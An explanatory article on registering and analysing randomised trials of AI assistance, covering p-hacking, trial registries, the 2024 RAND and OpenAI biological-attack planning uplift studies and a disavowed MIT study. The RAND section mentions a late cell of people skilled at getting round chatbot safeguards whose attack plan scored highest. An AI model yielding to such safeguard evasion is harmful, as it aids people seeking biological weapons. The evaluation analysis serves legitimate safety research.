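# Pre-registration and reporting standards for randomised trials of AI assistance in laboratory work

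## How randomised trials are registered, analysed and reported

A randomised controlled trial (RCT) is an experiment that assigns participants to groups by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the treatment. Medical researchers have used such trials since the middle of the twentieth century to test whether drugs work. More recently, AI developers, research institutes and universities have used them to test whether people do laboratory work better with an AI system than without one. Researchers call this improvement uplift. The interest is partly scientific and commercial, but much of it concerns safety, because an assistant that can guide a beginner through ordinary biology might also help someone who means harm. Many of these trials therefore use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

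A trial produces far more numbers than its report can include, and the people who choose which ones to report often have a stake in the answer. To limit that choice, researchers in medicine, and later in psychology and economics, began writing down their plan before the data existed, filing it where outsiders could check the date, and reporting their results against it.

### An invented trial

Suppose a university team wants to know whether an assistant built on a large language model (LLM) helps beginners in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical work with biological or chemical materials. The team recruits 150 students with no laboratory training. Each student has five days to grow a clean culture of baker's yeast and complete four smaller exercises, such as mixing a solution to a given strength. The team splits the students equally into two groups, called arms. Students in the LLM arm may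 use the assistant and the web, while students in the Internet arm may use only the web. The choice of comparison limits what the team can learn, because almost any source of information would look good against no help at all.

A computer assigns the students to arms at random. If students chose their own arm, the keener ones might choose the assistant, and researchers could mistake the effect of their keenness for the effect of the assistant. Random assignment removes any systematic link between students' traits and their arm, including traits nobody thought to measure. Sometimes researchers have to randomise whole groups. In *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, the plan for an English trial with science teachers, Roy, Aston and colleagues allocated entire schools to one arm or the other, because teachers who prepare lessons together could have shared the tool with colleagues in the wrong arm.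 Students at neighbouring benches could share an assistant in the same way.

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm. The students know whether they have a chatbot, but the staff who inspect the cultures don't need to know who does, so the team labels each dish with a code number. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, similarly planned to have student essays marked by independent graders who knew neither the writer nor the writer's arm. Assessors and analysts cannot favour one arm, even unintentionally, until unblinding, when they learn the assignments.

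Next the team names its primary outcome, the one result on which the main conclusion will rest. In this trial, it is whether the student produced a clean yeast culture within five days. The four exercises become secondary outcomes. To judge the primary outcome, the team will compute a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the assistant made no difference. People often misread it as the probability that the assistant makes no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below 5%, which means an assistant with no effect will appear to help or harm in one trial out of twenty.

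A two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction. A one-sided test can detect a difference only in the direction the team predicted, but it needs less evidence to reach the significance threshold. The team then can't report the opposite result as a finding, which matters when a chatbot might mislead beginners. Contractor and Reyes predicted a direction for each of their hypotheses, with better essays while students had AI and worse test scores afterwards. Roy and colleagues predicted only that preparation time would differ between the arms. Either choice is defensible if the team makes it before seeing the data. A researcher who picks the favourable direction after seeing the data and then runs a one-sided test at 5% doubles the false-positive rate to 10%.

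The number of students the team needs depends on power, the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If 30% of beginners succeed with the web alone and the team wants to detect a rise to 50%, a trial with 75 students in each arm has about 71% power with a two-sided test and about 81% with a one-sided test. Power can also affect what a trial measures. The funder of the teacher trial first wanted to study pupils' attainment. Roy and colleagues calculated that they would need 156 schools to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Only about a third of the available test covered the term's topics, which would have reduced the effect they had to detect to about 0.07, so they measured teachers' preparation time instead.

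In pre-registration, usually called trial registration in medicine, the team lodges a time-stamped record of its hypotheses, outcomes and methods before the first student enters the laboratory. These records tend to be short, and Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that a registry entry often leaves a lot unclear about the statistical analysis. A longer document, the statistical analysis plan (SAP), gives the detail, and the analysts finish it before they learn who was in which arm.

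In the LLM arm 36 of 75 students succeed (48%), compared with 25 of 75 (33%) in the Internet arm. The risk ratio, one success rate divided by the other, is 1.44. By the usual approximation the two-sided p-value is 0.067 and the one-sided p-value is 0.034, so a team that chose a one-sided test would report a significant result where a team that chose a two-sided test would report a null one. Eight students in the LLM arm and five in the Internet arm stopped attending. The figures above count them as failures and so cover the full analysis set, which is all randomised participants in the arm to which the computer assigned them. A team could instead analyse only the per-protocol set, the participants who followed the trial's rules, such as minimum attendance. The success rates would then be 54% and 36%, and the two-sided p-value would fall to 0.034.

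None of these choices is fraudulent, and a statistician could defend each of them in print. But without a dated plan, readers cannot tell whether the team made them before or after seeing the results. The final report therefore has to separate planned analyses from post-hoc ones, which the team chose after seeing the results. A reporting guideline is a checklist of what such a report must contain. The guideline for randomised trials is CONSORT 2025. Its 30 items let readers judge the quality of a trial, but Hopewell and colleagues stress that the items do not themselves grade it.

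### How flexible analysis produces false positives

The invented team has five tasks. Suppose it had named no primary outcome and tested each task separately at the 5% threshold, and suppose the assistant is useless. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all five find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.774. The chance of at least one false positive is the remainder:

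1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

So an assistant that has no effect has a 23% chance of appearing to help with at least one task. In a real trial the same students do all the tasks, and a student who is good at one is probably good at others. This correlation lowers the chance, though it stays above 5%.

A standard remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With five tests at 1% each, the overall risk of a false positive falls back to about 4.9%. But the correction reduces power. With 75 students per arm, the chance of detecting the rise from 30% to 50% in a two-sided test falls from about 71% to about 47%, which is the practical argument for a single primary outcome. The correction also works only if the number of tests is known, and readers of an unregistered study don't know it.

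Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, estimated how often researchers who try several analyses without disclosing them would find an effect that doesn't exist. They generated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect, each starting with two groups of 20 observations, and analysed each sample in several ways. They counted a false positive whenever at least one analysis was statistically significant.

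| Freedom allowed to the researcher | False positives at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Test two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per group if the first 20 show no effect | 7.7% |
| Adjust for gender, or test whether the effect differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and leave one out, or keep all three | 12.6% |
| Outcomes and sample size together | 14.4% |
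| Outcomes, sample size and gender together | 30.9% |
| All four freedoms | 60.7% |

Each row has a counterpart in the yeast trial. The team could swap one task for another, recruit another batch of students if the first batch's results are disappointing, adjust for school biology grades, or drop a third arm that used an older model. Repeated checking produces more false positives than most people expect. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per group, tests again after adding one more to each group, and stops at the first significant result (or at 50 per group) gets a false positive 22% of the time.

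To demonstrate the problem with real participants, Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment in which listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" appeared to make 20 students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). This account was true but incomplete. The researchers had actually tested 34 students, left a third song out of the analysis, and checked the result after roughly every ten participants. The effect also disappeared (p = 0.33) unless they adjusted for the age of each student's father, one of about a dozen things they had asked about.

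The 61% is a worst case because it assumes a researcher who tries every combination and reports any success. It is a poor guide to how much of this flexibility scientists use in practice, but they do use some. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to looking at interim results before deciding whether to collect more data.

In 2011, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn proposed that researchers disclose every measure, condition and exclusion. By 2018 they were advocating pre-registration, because readers can check a dated plan but have to take a disclosure on trust (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018). They claimed that pre-registration makes a researcher "immune to suspicions of p-hacking", their term for running many analyses and reporting the ones that reach significance. That claim is too strong. In the yeast trial, a plan that named the outcome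 but didn't say how to handle dropouts would have protected no one from that suspicion. Contractor and Reyes wrote a careful plan but still list nine measures as primary outcomes, so avoiding false positives depends heavily on the correction for multiple tests that they also promised.

Pre-registration permits some practices that would otherwise look suspicious. The blog post *AsPredicted* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2015) gives the example of a team that commits to collecting at most 60 observations per group, in batches of 20, and to stopping early only if the p-value is below 0.022. The stricter threshold offsets the higher chance of a false positive that comes from testing the data more than once.

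The 2011 article asked for at least 20 participants per group, but by 2018 the same researchers called that number comically low. Even the difference in egg-salad consumption between people who like eggs and people who dislike them is hard to detect reliably with fewer than 50 per group. The researchers now advise readers to presume that a smaller study lacks power unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as repeated measurements of each person. Laboratory tasks may well show larger effects than surveys about food do, but anyone running a trial has to argue for that before it starts.

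### Heart trials before and after registration

If flexible analysis inflates success rates, those rates should fall when investigators have to declare their outcomes in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such a fall in 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

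Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. Tougher comparisons do not explain it, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. Nor does a loss of industry money, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. Kaplan and Irvin's best evidence for the role of registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to make such a measure the primary outcome after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked much like the earlier ones.

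Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that other things changed too. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. All of the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so no reanalysis of these 55 trials could separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over the same period. Some investigators may also have registered when their trial was well under way, since 18 of the 25 later trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list have a start year before 2000.

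The 8% rate of positive results in the heart trials should not be treated as typical of honest research. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 review of 120 very large trials across medicine, found that 33 had a significant result in favour of the treatment. The heart trials are consistent with the theory that registration curbs selective reporting, and they show how it could do so, but Kaplan and Irvin rightly make no causal claim.

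### Where trials are registered

Five registries come up most often. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn launched AsPredicted in December 2015 to make pre-registration quick. The Open Science Framework (OSF), which belongs to the US non-profit Center for Open Science, holds almost 300,000 registrations, according to the center's *osf changes a note to users*. The US National Library of Medicine runs ClinicalTrials.gov, which LIMSWiki's *Clinical trials registry* describes as the first online registry and still the largest. ISRCTN is based in Britain and is mainly for health research. The American Economic Association (AEA) runs a registry for randomised trials in the social sciences.

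| Registry | What researchers supply | When the entry becomes public | How changes appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsPredicted | Answers to eight short questions, among them whether data already exist, the main outcome, the exact analyses, the exclusions and the sample size | When an author decides, or never | Nobody can alter a public entry |
| OSF | A completed template or a free document of any length, with files | At once, or after an embargo of up to four years | The original stays frozen; authors can add a dated update |
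| ClinicalTrials.gov | Purpose, design, eligibility, locations, recruitment status, primary and secondary outcomes | After a check by the library's staff | A public history keeps each dated version |
| ISRCTN | Similar fields, plus ethics approval, funding and data sharing; protocol and SAP as attached files | After a check by the registry's staff | The entry carries a last-edited date, and each attached file has its own |
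| AEA registry | Fields on the intervention, outcomes and design; a pre-analysis plan of any length is optional | On registration, though authors can hide some fields until later | A public history keeps each dated version |

The most important difference between registries is whether an entry can stay private permanently. ZBW's *Three in One for Open Science* (2025) explains that an AsPredicted entry is private unless an author publishes it. This protects ideas from rivals, but it would also let a dishonest team register two contradictory plans and reveal only the one that matched the results, or hide a trial that failed. Charles University's guide for researchers contrasts this with OSF, where every entry eventually becomes public. The delay can be four years, which is a long time in a field where the AI model under test may be obsolete within one.

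Readers can also mistake a team's OSF project page for its registration, because the two can look alike. LSHTM's *QuickGuide Preregistration* points out that researchers can keep modifying the files in a project but not those in a registration. Only a link to the registration therefore proves anything about timing. According to the Center for Open Science's *Changes to OSF Workflows*, OSF will stop allowing new projects from 16 November 2026 and make existing ones read-only on 19 February 2027. Registrations will continue as before, but trial teams will need somewhere else to store their data and materials.

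A registry number alone does not show that the plan came before the trial. ISRCTN's entry for a trial of ChatGPT for teachers, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (2024), has marked boxes for the protocol (the full description of a trial's design and methods), the SAP and the results, but the boxes for "Prospectively registered" and individual participant data are empty. The researchers enrolled their first participant on 1 February 2024 and their last on 12 March, but did not submit the entry until 17 July. They attached the protocol and the SAP on 23 July and received the registration on 25 July, six days before the trial's completion date.

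Even with the attached plan, an outsider cannot confirm from the registry that the primary outcome was in place before teachers began to fill in their diaries. The plan's version table gives no date, and Roy and colleagues mention in the plan that the free version of ChatGPT had gained features since the study began, so they must have finished this text after the start. They did file it before the stated end of the trial, and nothing here suggests that they adjusted it to the results. A trial can have a protocol, a statistical analysis plan or prospective registration without having the other two safeguards.

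### Who has to register

The law requires some medical trials to be registered. The US Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov and, according to Kaplan and Irvin, required registration of trials of drugs, biological products and devices for serious or life-threatening diseases. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 extended this requirement to most controlled trials of such products beyond the earliest phase, and also made sponsors post results.

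In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it before enrolling the first participant. Hopewell and colleagues report that registrations then rose sharply. They also cite a World Health Organization statement that calls registration of all interventional trials "a scientific, ethical and moral responsibility". In a 2014 survey of 168 high-impact medical journals, only 78 required registration as a condition of submission. Some investigators still do not register their trials.

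Most trials of AI in laboratory work fall outside these rules. The American statutes apply to products that the Food and Drug Administration regulates, and a general-purpose chatbot that explains how to grow yeast is not one of them. The journal editors' rule covers studies that assign people to a health-related intervention to measure its effect on health, whereas the yeast trial measures whether a culture grew. Many AI trials also first appear as preprints or company reports, which don't need a journal editor's approval. University ethics committees review such studies, as Middlebury College's did for Contractor and Reyes, but their approval does not make a dated analysis plan public.

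A team that registers a trial of this kind usually does so by choice, and also chooses the registry, the level of detail and the release date. Registries built for medicine accept such trials, although some of their fields are slightly ill-suited to them. For example, the ISRCTN entry for the ChatGPT trial classifies the study as "Treatment" and gives the health condition as "Teacher workload".

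## The 2024 trials of planning tasks by OpenAI and RAND

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a randomised comparison between people who had an LLM and people who had only the internet. Both studies concerned the planning of biological attacks, and participants did only written work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, class them as studies of text-based planning and information retrieval, unlike their own trial in a working laboratory.

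Neither publication mentions a registry entry or a published statistical analysis plan, nor do the critics who reviewed the two studies in early 2024. Both teams may have had private plans, but there is no evidence that either registered its study. Registration mattered little for RAND's result, which was null on any reasonable analysis, but a good deal for OpenAI's, because its statistical significance depended on how one counted the tests.

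### RAND's comparison of twelve teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a trial in which researchers played malicious actors in twelve teams of three, called cells. Three cells worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, one also had a chatbot identified as LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. The models dated from the summer of 2023, and the report doesn't name them. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write an operational plan.

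Four biology experts and four security experts then scored each plan's feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored alone, then met for two days. For each plan, the lowest scorer and then the highest scorer explained their scores, and after a discussion everyone scored again. The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product), which is lower than the ordinary average when the two scores differ. A plan with a 5 and a 1 gets 2.2 instead of 3. Mouton and colleagues don't say whether the experts knew which cells had used a chatbot.

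Cells with an LLM averaged 3.30 and cells without one averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). LLM A's cells scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells (p = 0.87), and LLM B's cells scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). None of the plans scored in the range that the experts labelled satisfactory.

This is weak evidence of no effect. The trial randomised whole cells, so it compares eight scores with four, although 36 people took part. Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point. They also estimate that a sample ten times larger would make a difference of 0.22 significant. Redoing their test on the twelve published scores shows that 1.0 is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. A true effect of that size would have produced a significant result only about half the time, and 80%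 power would have required a true effect of about 1.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.8. On the same scores, the sample would have to be about sixteen times larger, not ten, for a difference of 0.22 to be significant.

RAND ran three extra cells, all on the third scenario with an LLM. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third consisted of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards. RAND added it after seeing the regular cells struggle with refusals, and its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. Only four experts scored that plan, and they did so without the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credit the cell's success mainly to diligent reading of the scientific literature.

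The estimate depends on which of these cells are included. With the regular cells alone, the LLM cells score 0.22 points lower than the internet-only cells. Adding the two inexperienced cells widens the gap to 0.55 points, while adding only the late, skilled cell reduces it to almost zero. None of these differences is statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues based their main comparison on the twelve regular cells, which was sensible because the extra cells had no internet-only counterparts. But readers have to trust that they chose this comparison before seeing the scores.

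RAND published a methodology report in 2023 describing the research design and the red-team approach. It is the closest thing to a public protocol for either study. RAND's 2024 report cites it for the design and for the definition of a meaningful advantage to an attacker, but not for any statistical test.

RAND's headline conclusion went further than its data. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND as concluding that LLMs do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and suggests that this may be an overstatement because the teams only wrote plans. RAND acknowledges in the report's closing pages that the results could not disprove the existence of a risk. The finding was also specific to the models available at the time. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users fell back on search engines, so the exercise tested a product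 with safeguards more than it tested what the model knew. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, that newer models can already guide a motivated user.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

For OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues individually tested 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. They randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet plus GPT-4, making four groups of 25.

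The students used the standard version of GPT-4, while the experts used a research version that answered hazardous questions without refusing. OpenAI judged the research version too sensitive to give to the students. In a loose text search, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. Any difference in uplift between the two groups therefore combines the effect of expertise with the effect of a less restricted model.

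Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages and wrote one research task for each. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Participants did the tasks in random order, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. Most needed about three hours, and two of the 100 participants ran out of time.

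OpenAI measured five things:

- accuracy, meaning whether an answer included the key steps (scored from 1 to 10)
- completeness, meaning whether it included the details needed to carry them out (1 to 10)
- innovation, meaning whether it found a new approach (1 to 10)
- the time taken
- the participant's own rating of the difficulty (1 to 10)

An expert from Gryphon graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the grades, and an automated grader checked them again. Someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in the same part of the answer. Walsh points out that a person who made one early mistake could score much like a person who knew nothing. The rule reflects how laboratory work fails, but it probably also adds noise to the scores, which reduces statistical power.

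GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on average and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI saw no clear effect on innovation, time or perceived difficulty. It also suspected that part of the gain in completeness was an artefact, because a chatbot writes everything down, while people searching the web may not record every detail they find. It concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive.

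The two studies are not fully independent, because Gryphon contributed to both. It designed and graded OpenAI's tasks, and it supplied 18 of the 45 people in RAND's cells and two of RAND's eight judges. If its specialists were wrong about what makes a plan workable, the results of both studies would partly reflect that error.

### Fifty comparisons or one

In an appendix, OpenAI explains that it ran a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages, on every measure for every task in each group of participants. It does not state the total, but five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests. At a 5% threshold, 50 independent tests of an assistant that had no effect would produce at least one false positive 92% of the time. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, as in the yeast trial. For 50 tests, this lowers the threshold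 to 0.1%. No difference met it. OpenAI also ran Mann-Whitney tests, which compare ranks instead of averages, and again found no significant differences.

The significance threshold depends on which comparisons are counted. The last column of the table below gives the smallest gap, in standard deviations, that would reach significance in a one-sided t-test with 25 people per arm. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

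| Comparisons that count | Number of tests | Corrected threshold | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five measures, each task, both groups | 50 | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Accuracy only, each task, both groups | 10 | 0.5% | 0.76 |
| Total accuracy, experts and students separately | 2 | 2.5% | 0.57 |
| Total accuracy, one group only | 1 | 5% | 0.47 |

Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. This trial had about an 87% chance of detecting an effect of that size with a single test at the 5% significance level, but about a 34% chance in any one of 50 tests at the 0.1% level.

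In a footnote on the same page, OpenAI writes that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so made no adjustment for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". The footnote doesn't give the p-value or make clear whether the difference is for the experts, the students or both. But if OpenAI also applied the 0.1% threshold to total accuracy, the p-value must have been between 0.1% and 5%.

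The footnote's analysis drops the correction and also pools the five tasks into one score per person. Pooling makes an effect easier to detect even at the same threshold, because luck on one task partly cancels luck on another. If scores on any two tasks correlate at 0.3, averaging all five shrinks the standard deviation by about a third, which makes the same gain about one and a half times as large relative to the standard deviation. Both the correction and testing the tasks one by one would therefore have obscured the effect.

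Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who run many unrelated tests with no hypothesis in mind, whereas OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that an LLM makes people more accurate, and needed only one test of it. He described the outcome as the opposite of p-hacking, because a needless correction made a result look weaker than it was, though he guessed that OpenAI had done this by accident. He called for a larger trial with experts and a single pre-registered test, without the correction.

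Marcus has a good case for choosing accuracy. OpenAI's summary leads with it, and a correction for 50 tests gives a participant's opinion of how hard a question was the same weight as whether the answer was right. The correction is also stricter than necessary when measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness surely do, since graders scored both from the same answer. Still, Marcus named accuracy as the obvious test after he had seen the graphs. Someone who thought the main danger was new methods of attack might have chosen innovation instead and found no significant effect.

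Marcus's supporting evidence is weaker than his main argument. He notes that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coins landing the same way up, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 25 people in each arm did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly stronger biologists in the GPT-4 arm, they would tend to do better on every task. If scores on any two tasks correlated at 0.5, a useless assistant would appear to help on all five about one time in six.

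Marcus also points out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with one of the 25 without it, and he reads this as a fourfold increase in success. That ratio rests on five people, and a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives a p-value of 0.17. OpenAI's own tests of the high scores were not significant either. Marcus also complains that OpenAI never said which significance test it used, but the appendix names it.

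Walsh, reviewing the argument in March 2024, agreed that the results would have been significant without the correction and reported no reply from OpenAI. The closest OpenAI came to an answer was a warning on its original page that ordinary statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, while in a test for dangerous capabilities a false negative may do far more harm. It did not say which methods would suit such tests better.

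That warning weakens the case for OpenAI's choice of correction. A strict threshold works against the sponsor in most drug trials, where the sponsor hopes for a positive result, but it favours a developer testing its own model for danger, since the developer would usually prefer to find nothing. Nothing suggests that OpenAI exploited this, and a company trying to hide the result would be unlikely to have published the footnote. Still, the more conservative test can't be assumed to be the more honest one in trials of this kind.

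### What a registered primary outcome would have settled

If OpenAI had registered the experts' mean accuracy across the five tasks as its primary outcome, with a single one-sided test at the 5% level, it would have fixed in advance the measure, the pooling of tasks and the decision not to correct for multiple comparisons. If the footnote refers to the experts, as the larger gain suggests, the main finding would then have been that GPT-4 produced a statistically significant uplift. The other comparisons would have been secondary, and correcting for multiple comparisons among them would not have changed the main result.

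OpenAI could also have registered all 50 comparisons as primary, along with the correction, and its published conclusion would then have stood. Marcus could still have rightly called the design poor, but readers would have known that OpenAI chose it before seeing the data.

A primary outcome also leaves many smaller choices open, which a statistical analysis plan (SAP) settles. It would specify whether to use a t-test or the Mann-Whitney test if the two disagreed, and how to score the two people who ran out of time. It would also cover rule-breaking. OpenAI told participants in the internet-only arm that using any generative AI would disqualify them, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention whether anyone was disqualified.

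Participants in the GPT-4 arm could choose whether to use the model, and some never did. OpenAI kept them in the comparison, so it measured the effect of having access to GPT-4, which may be smaller than the effect of using it. A plan would state this as the estimand, an exact description of the effect a trial sets out to estimate. OpenAI defends its choice by arguing that real attackers might also ignore a useful tool.

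No plan could have fixed the other weaknesses, most of which OpenAI lists itself. The students were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Participants worked alone against a time limit, and GPT-4 had no web browsing or data-analysis tools. Good written answers don't show that anyone could do the physical work. The trial was also too small to detect anything but very large effects. This was partly deliberate, because every additional participant is another person who has spent hours reading about biological threats. A power calculation in a registry entry would have exposed the problem before the trial started, but there would still have been that reason to limit the number of participants.

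No one knew how much uplift would be dangerous. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern, and also tried other thresholds. Registering the threshold of 8 would have prevented OpenAI from changing it afterwards, but would not have shown that an expert who scores 8 on a written task is any closer to producing a weapon than one who scores 6. OpenAI said that setting such a threshold needed more research.

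## The disavowed study of AI in a materials laboratory

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper online about AI among working scientists. Six months later MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data. Everyone accepted the scores in OpenAI's trial, from earlier in 2024, as genuine, and its critics argued about how to test them. Registration exists mainly to stop researchers from choosing among analyses of real data, and how far it helps when the data may not be real is much less clear.

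### The claimed trial

Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described the research laboratory of a large, unnamed US firm, which developed materials for healthcare, optics and industrial manufacturing. He wrote that the laboratory had introduced an AI tool that proposed new compounds likely to have a given set of properties, which scientists then evaluated and tested. The firm, he reported, had randomly assigned 221 teams, containing 1,018 scientists, to three waves. The first wave received the tool in May 2022 and the others followed at intervals of about six months, so teams still waiting could serve as the comparison.

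By his account, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, patent filings rose by 39% and product prototypes rose by 17%. The least productive third of scientists gained little, he said, while the output of the top tenth rose by 81%. He attributed this gap mostly to the top scientists' skill in judging the tool's suggestions. He also reported a survey with 447 responses, in which 82% of scientists said they were less satisfied with their work.

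Taken at face value, the design was strong. It had ten times as many participants as OpenAI's trial, and its outcomes came from records that a firm would keep anyway. It also involved choices that a statistical analysis plan should settle. Toner-Rodgers left out scientists who quit or changed teams, so he did not analyse the full analysis set. He measured the headline effects over the last five months of his data, from February to June 2024. According to his timetable, every team had the tool by then, so he had no untreated teams for a direct comparison, and the estimates depended on how his statistical model used the earlier months.

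### Praise, doubts and disavowal

In November 2025, Dugan and Lahart of the *Wall Street Journal* reconstructed the events in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. Toner-Rodgers presented the study at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, a witness cited it in testimony to Congress, and *Nature* highlighted it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* also lists the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service among those who referred to it. The eminent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it in the press. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but no refereed journal had published it.

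On 5 January 2025, the computer scientist Charles Elkan emailed Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the paper's integrity. He thought the tool sounded too good to have existed at its supposed date. He also knew of only two US materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and could not see why either would keep such a success quiet. Later that month, Corning filed a complaint with the World Intellectual Property Organization about a web address combining its name with "research". The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address. He did not respond, and Corning won control of it.

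In *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, posted on the blog The BS Detector on the day of MIT's announcement, a materials scientist doubted that any firm had hundreds of similar-sized teams spread so evenly across metals, polymers, ceramics and biomaterials. The blogger also asked why a company would run such an experiment and then give the data to a first-year student instead of publishing it, and pointed out that nearly every analysis gave a clear, significant result, which is rare in research on anything so complicated. The blogger calls the work entirely fraudulent, which is more than MIT has said, but admits to having the benefit of hindsight.

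MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025) quotes a letter from the university's discipline committee to the website that hosted the paper. The committee wrote that MIT had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and none in the truth of the research. It asked the site to mark the paper as withdrawn because Toner-Rodgers had not requested this himself, although MIT had directed him to. Acemoglu and Autor, who had taken their concerns to MIT, endorsed the committee's conclusion.

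MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy law. It described its announcement as a way to mitigate the effects of misconduct but did not say what the misconduct was, including whether it was fabrication or falsification. Under MIT's *Procedures for Dealing with Academic Misconduct in Research and Scholarship*, fabrication is making up data, and falsification includes altering or omitting data so that the record misleads.

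Toner-Rodgers has given a different account. According to Dugan and Lahart, he told other students in a WhatsApp message in May that he had obtained real data from a materials company. He said he faked an agreement to use the data when the company wanted to pull out, and called this a "huge and embarrassing act of dishonesty". He did not return the reporters' calls and messages. Corning and 3M told the reporters that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him, but this doesn't rule out another firm.

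### What registration could have exposed

There is no sign that anyone registered the study. Economists usually print a registry number in the footnote on a paper's first page. Toner-Rodgers's footnote lists his funding and an ethics approval but no registry number, and his descriptions of the rollout and the research design mention neither a registry entry nor an analysis plan. MIT's announcement and the *Journal*'s investigation don't mention one either.

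The rollout supposedly started in May 2022, but he told friends about a possible source of data only near the end of 2023. He could have filed an analysis plan before receiving the data, but only the firm could have registered the experiment before it began. If journals and seminar organisers had required a registry entry dated before May 2022, they would have had to ask who at the firm was responsible for the trial, and a search for that person would probably have shown whether the trial took place.

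Naming the site would have been the easiest safeguard. Registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov record where a trial takes place, and anyone who knew the firm's name could have written to it. Instead, Elkan had to guess which firm it was, and the two companies' denials appeared in the *Journal* a year after the paper did. Firms often insist on anonymity, but an author can still give the name to a journal editor in confidence. The editor should then find the firm's contact details independently, because an outsider can easily register a convincing web address, as the dispute over Corning's name shows. The organization's reported finding in that dispute covers only who registered the address, not how he used it.

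Ethics approval before the trial began would have added a dated document and a second institution that knew about the trial. The approval that Toner-Rodgers cited covers only the survey, which he said he sent out in May and June 2024, two years after the rollout began. That limited scope is not suspicious in itself, since a company can try new software on its staff without asking a university. Ethics committees work largely from what applicants send them, so a committee that never contacted the firm might have accepted a forged agreement like the one Toner-Rodgers says he made.

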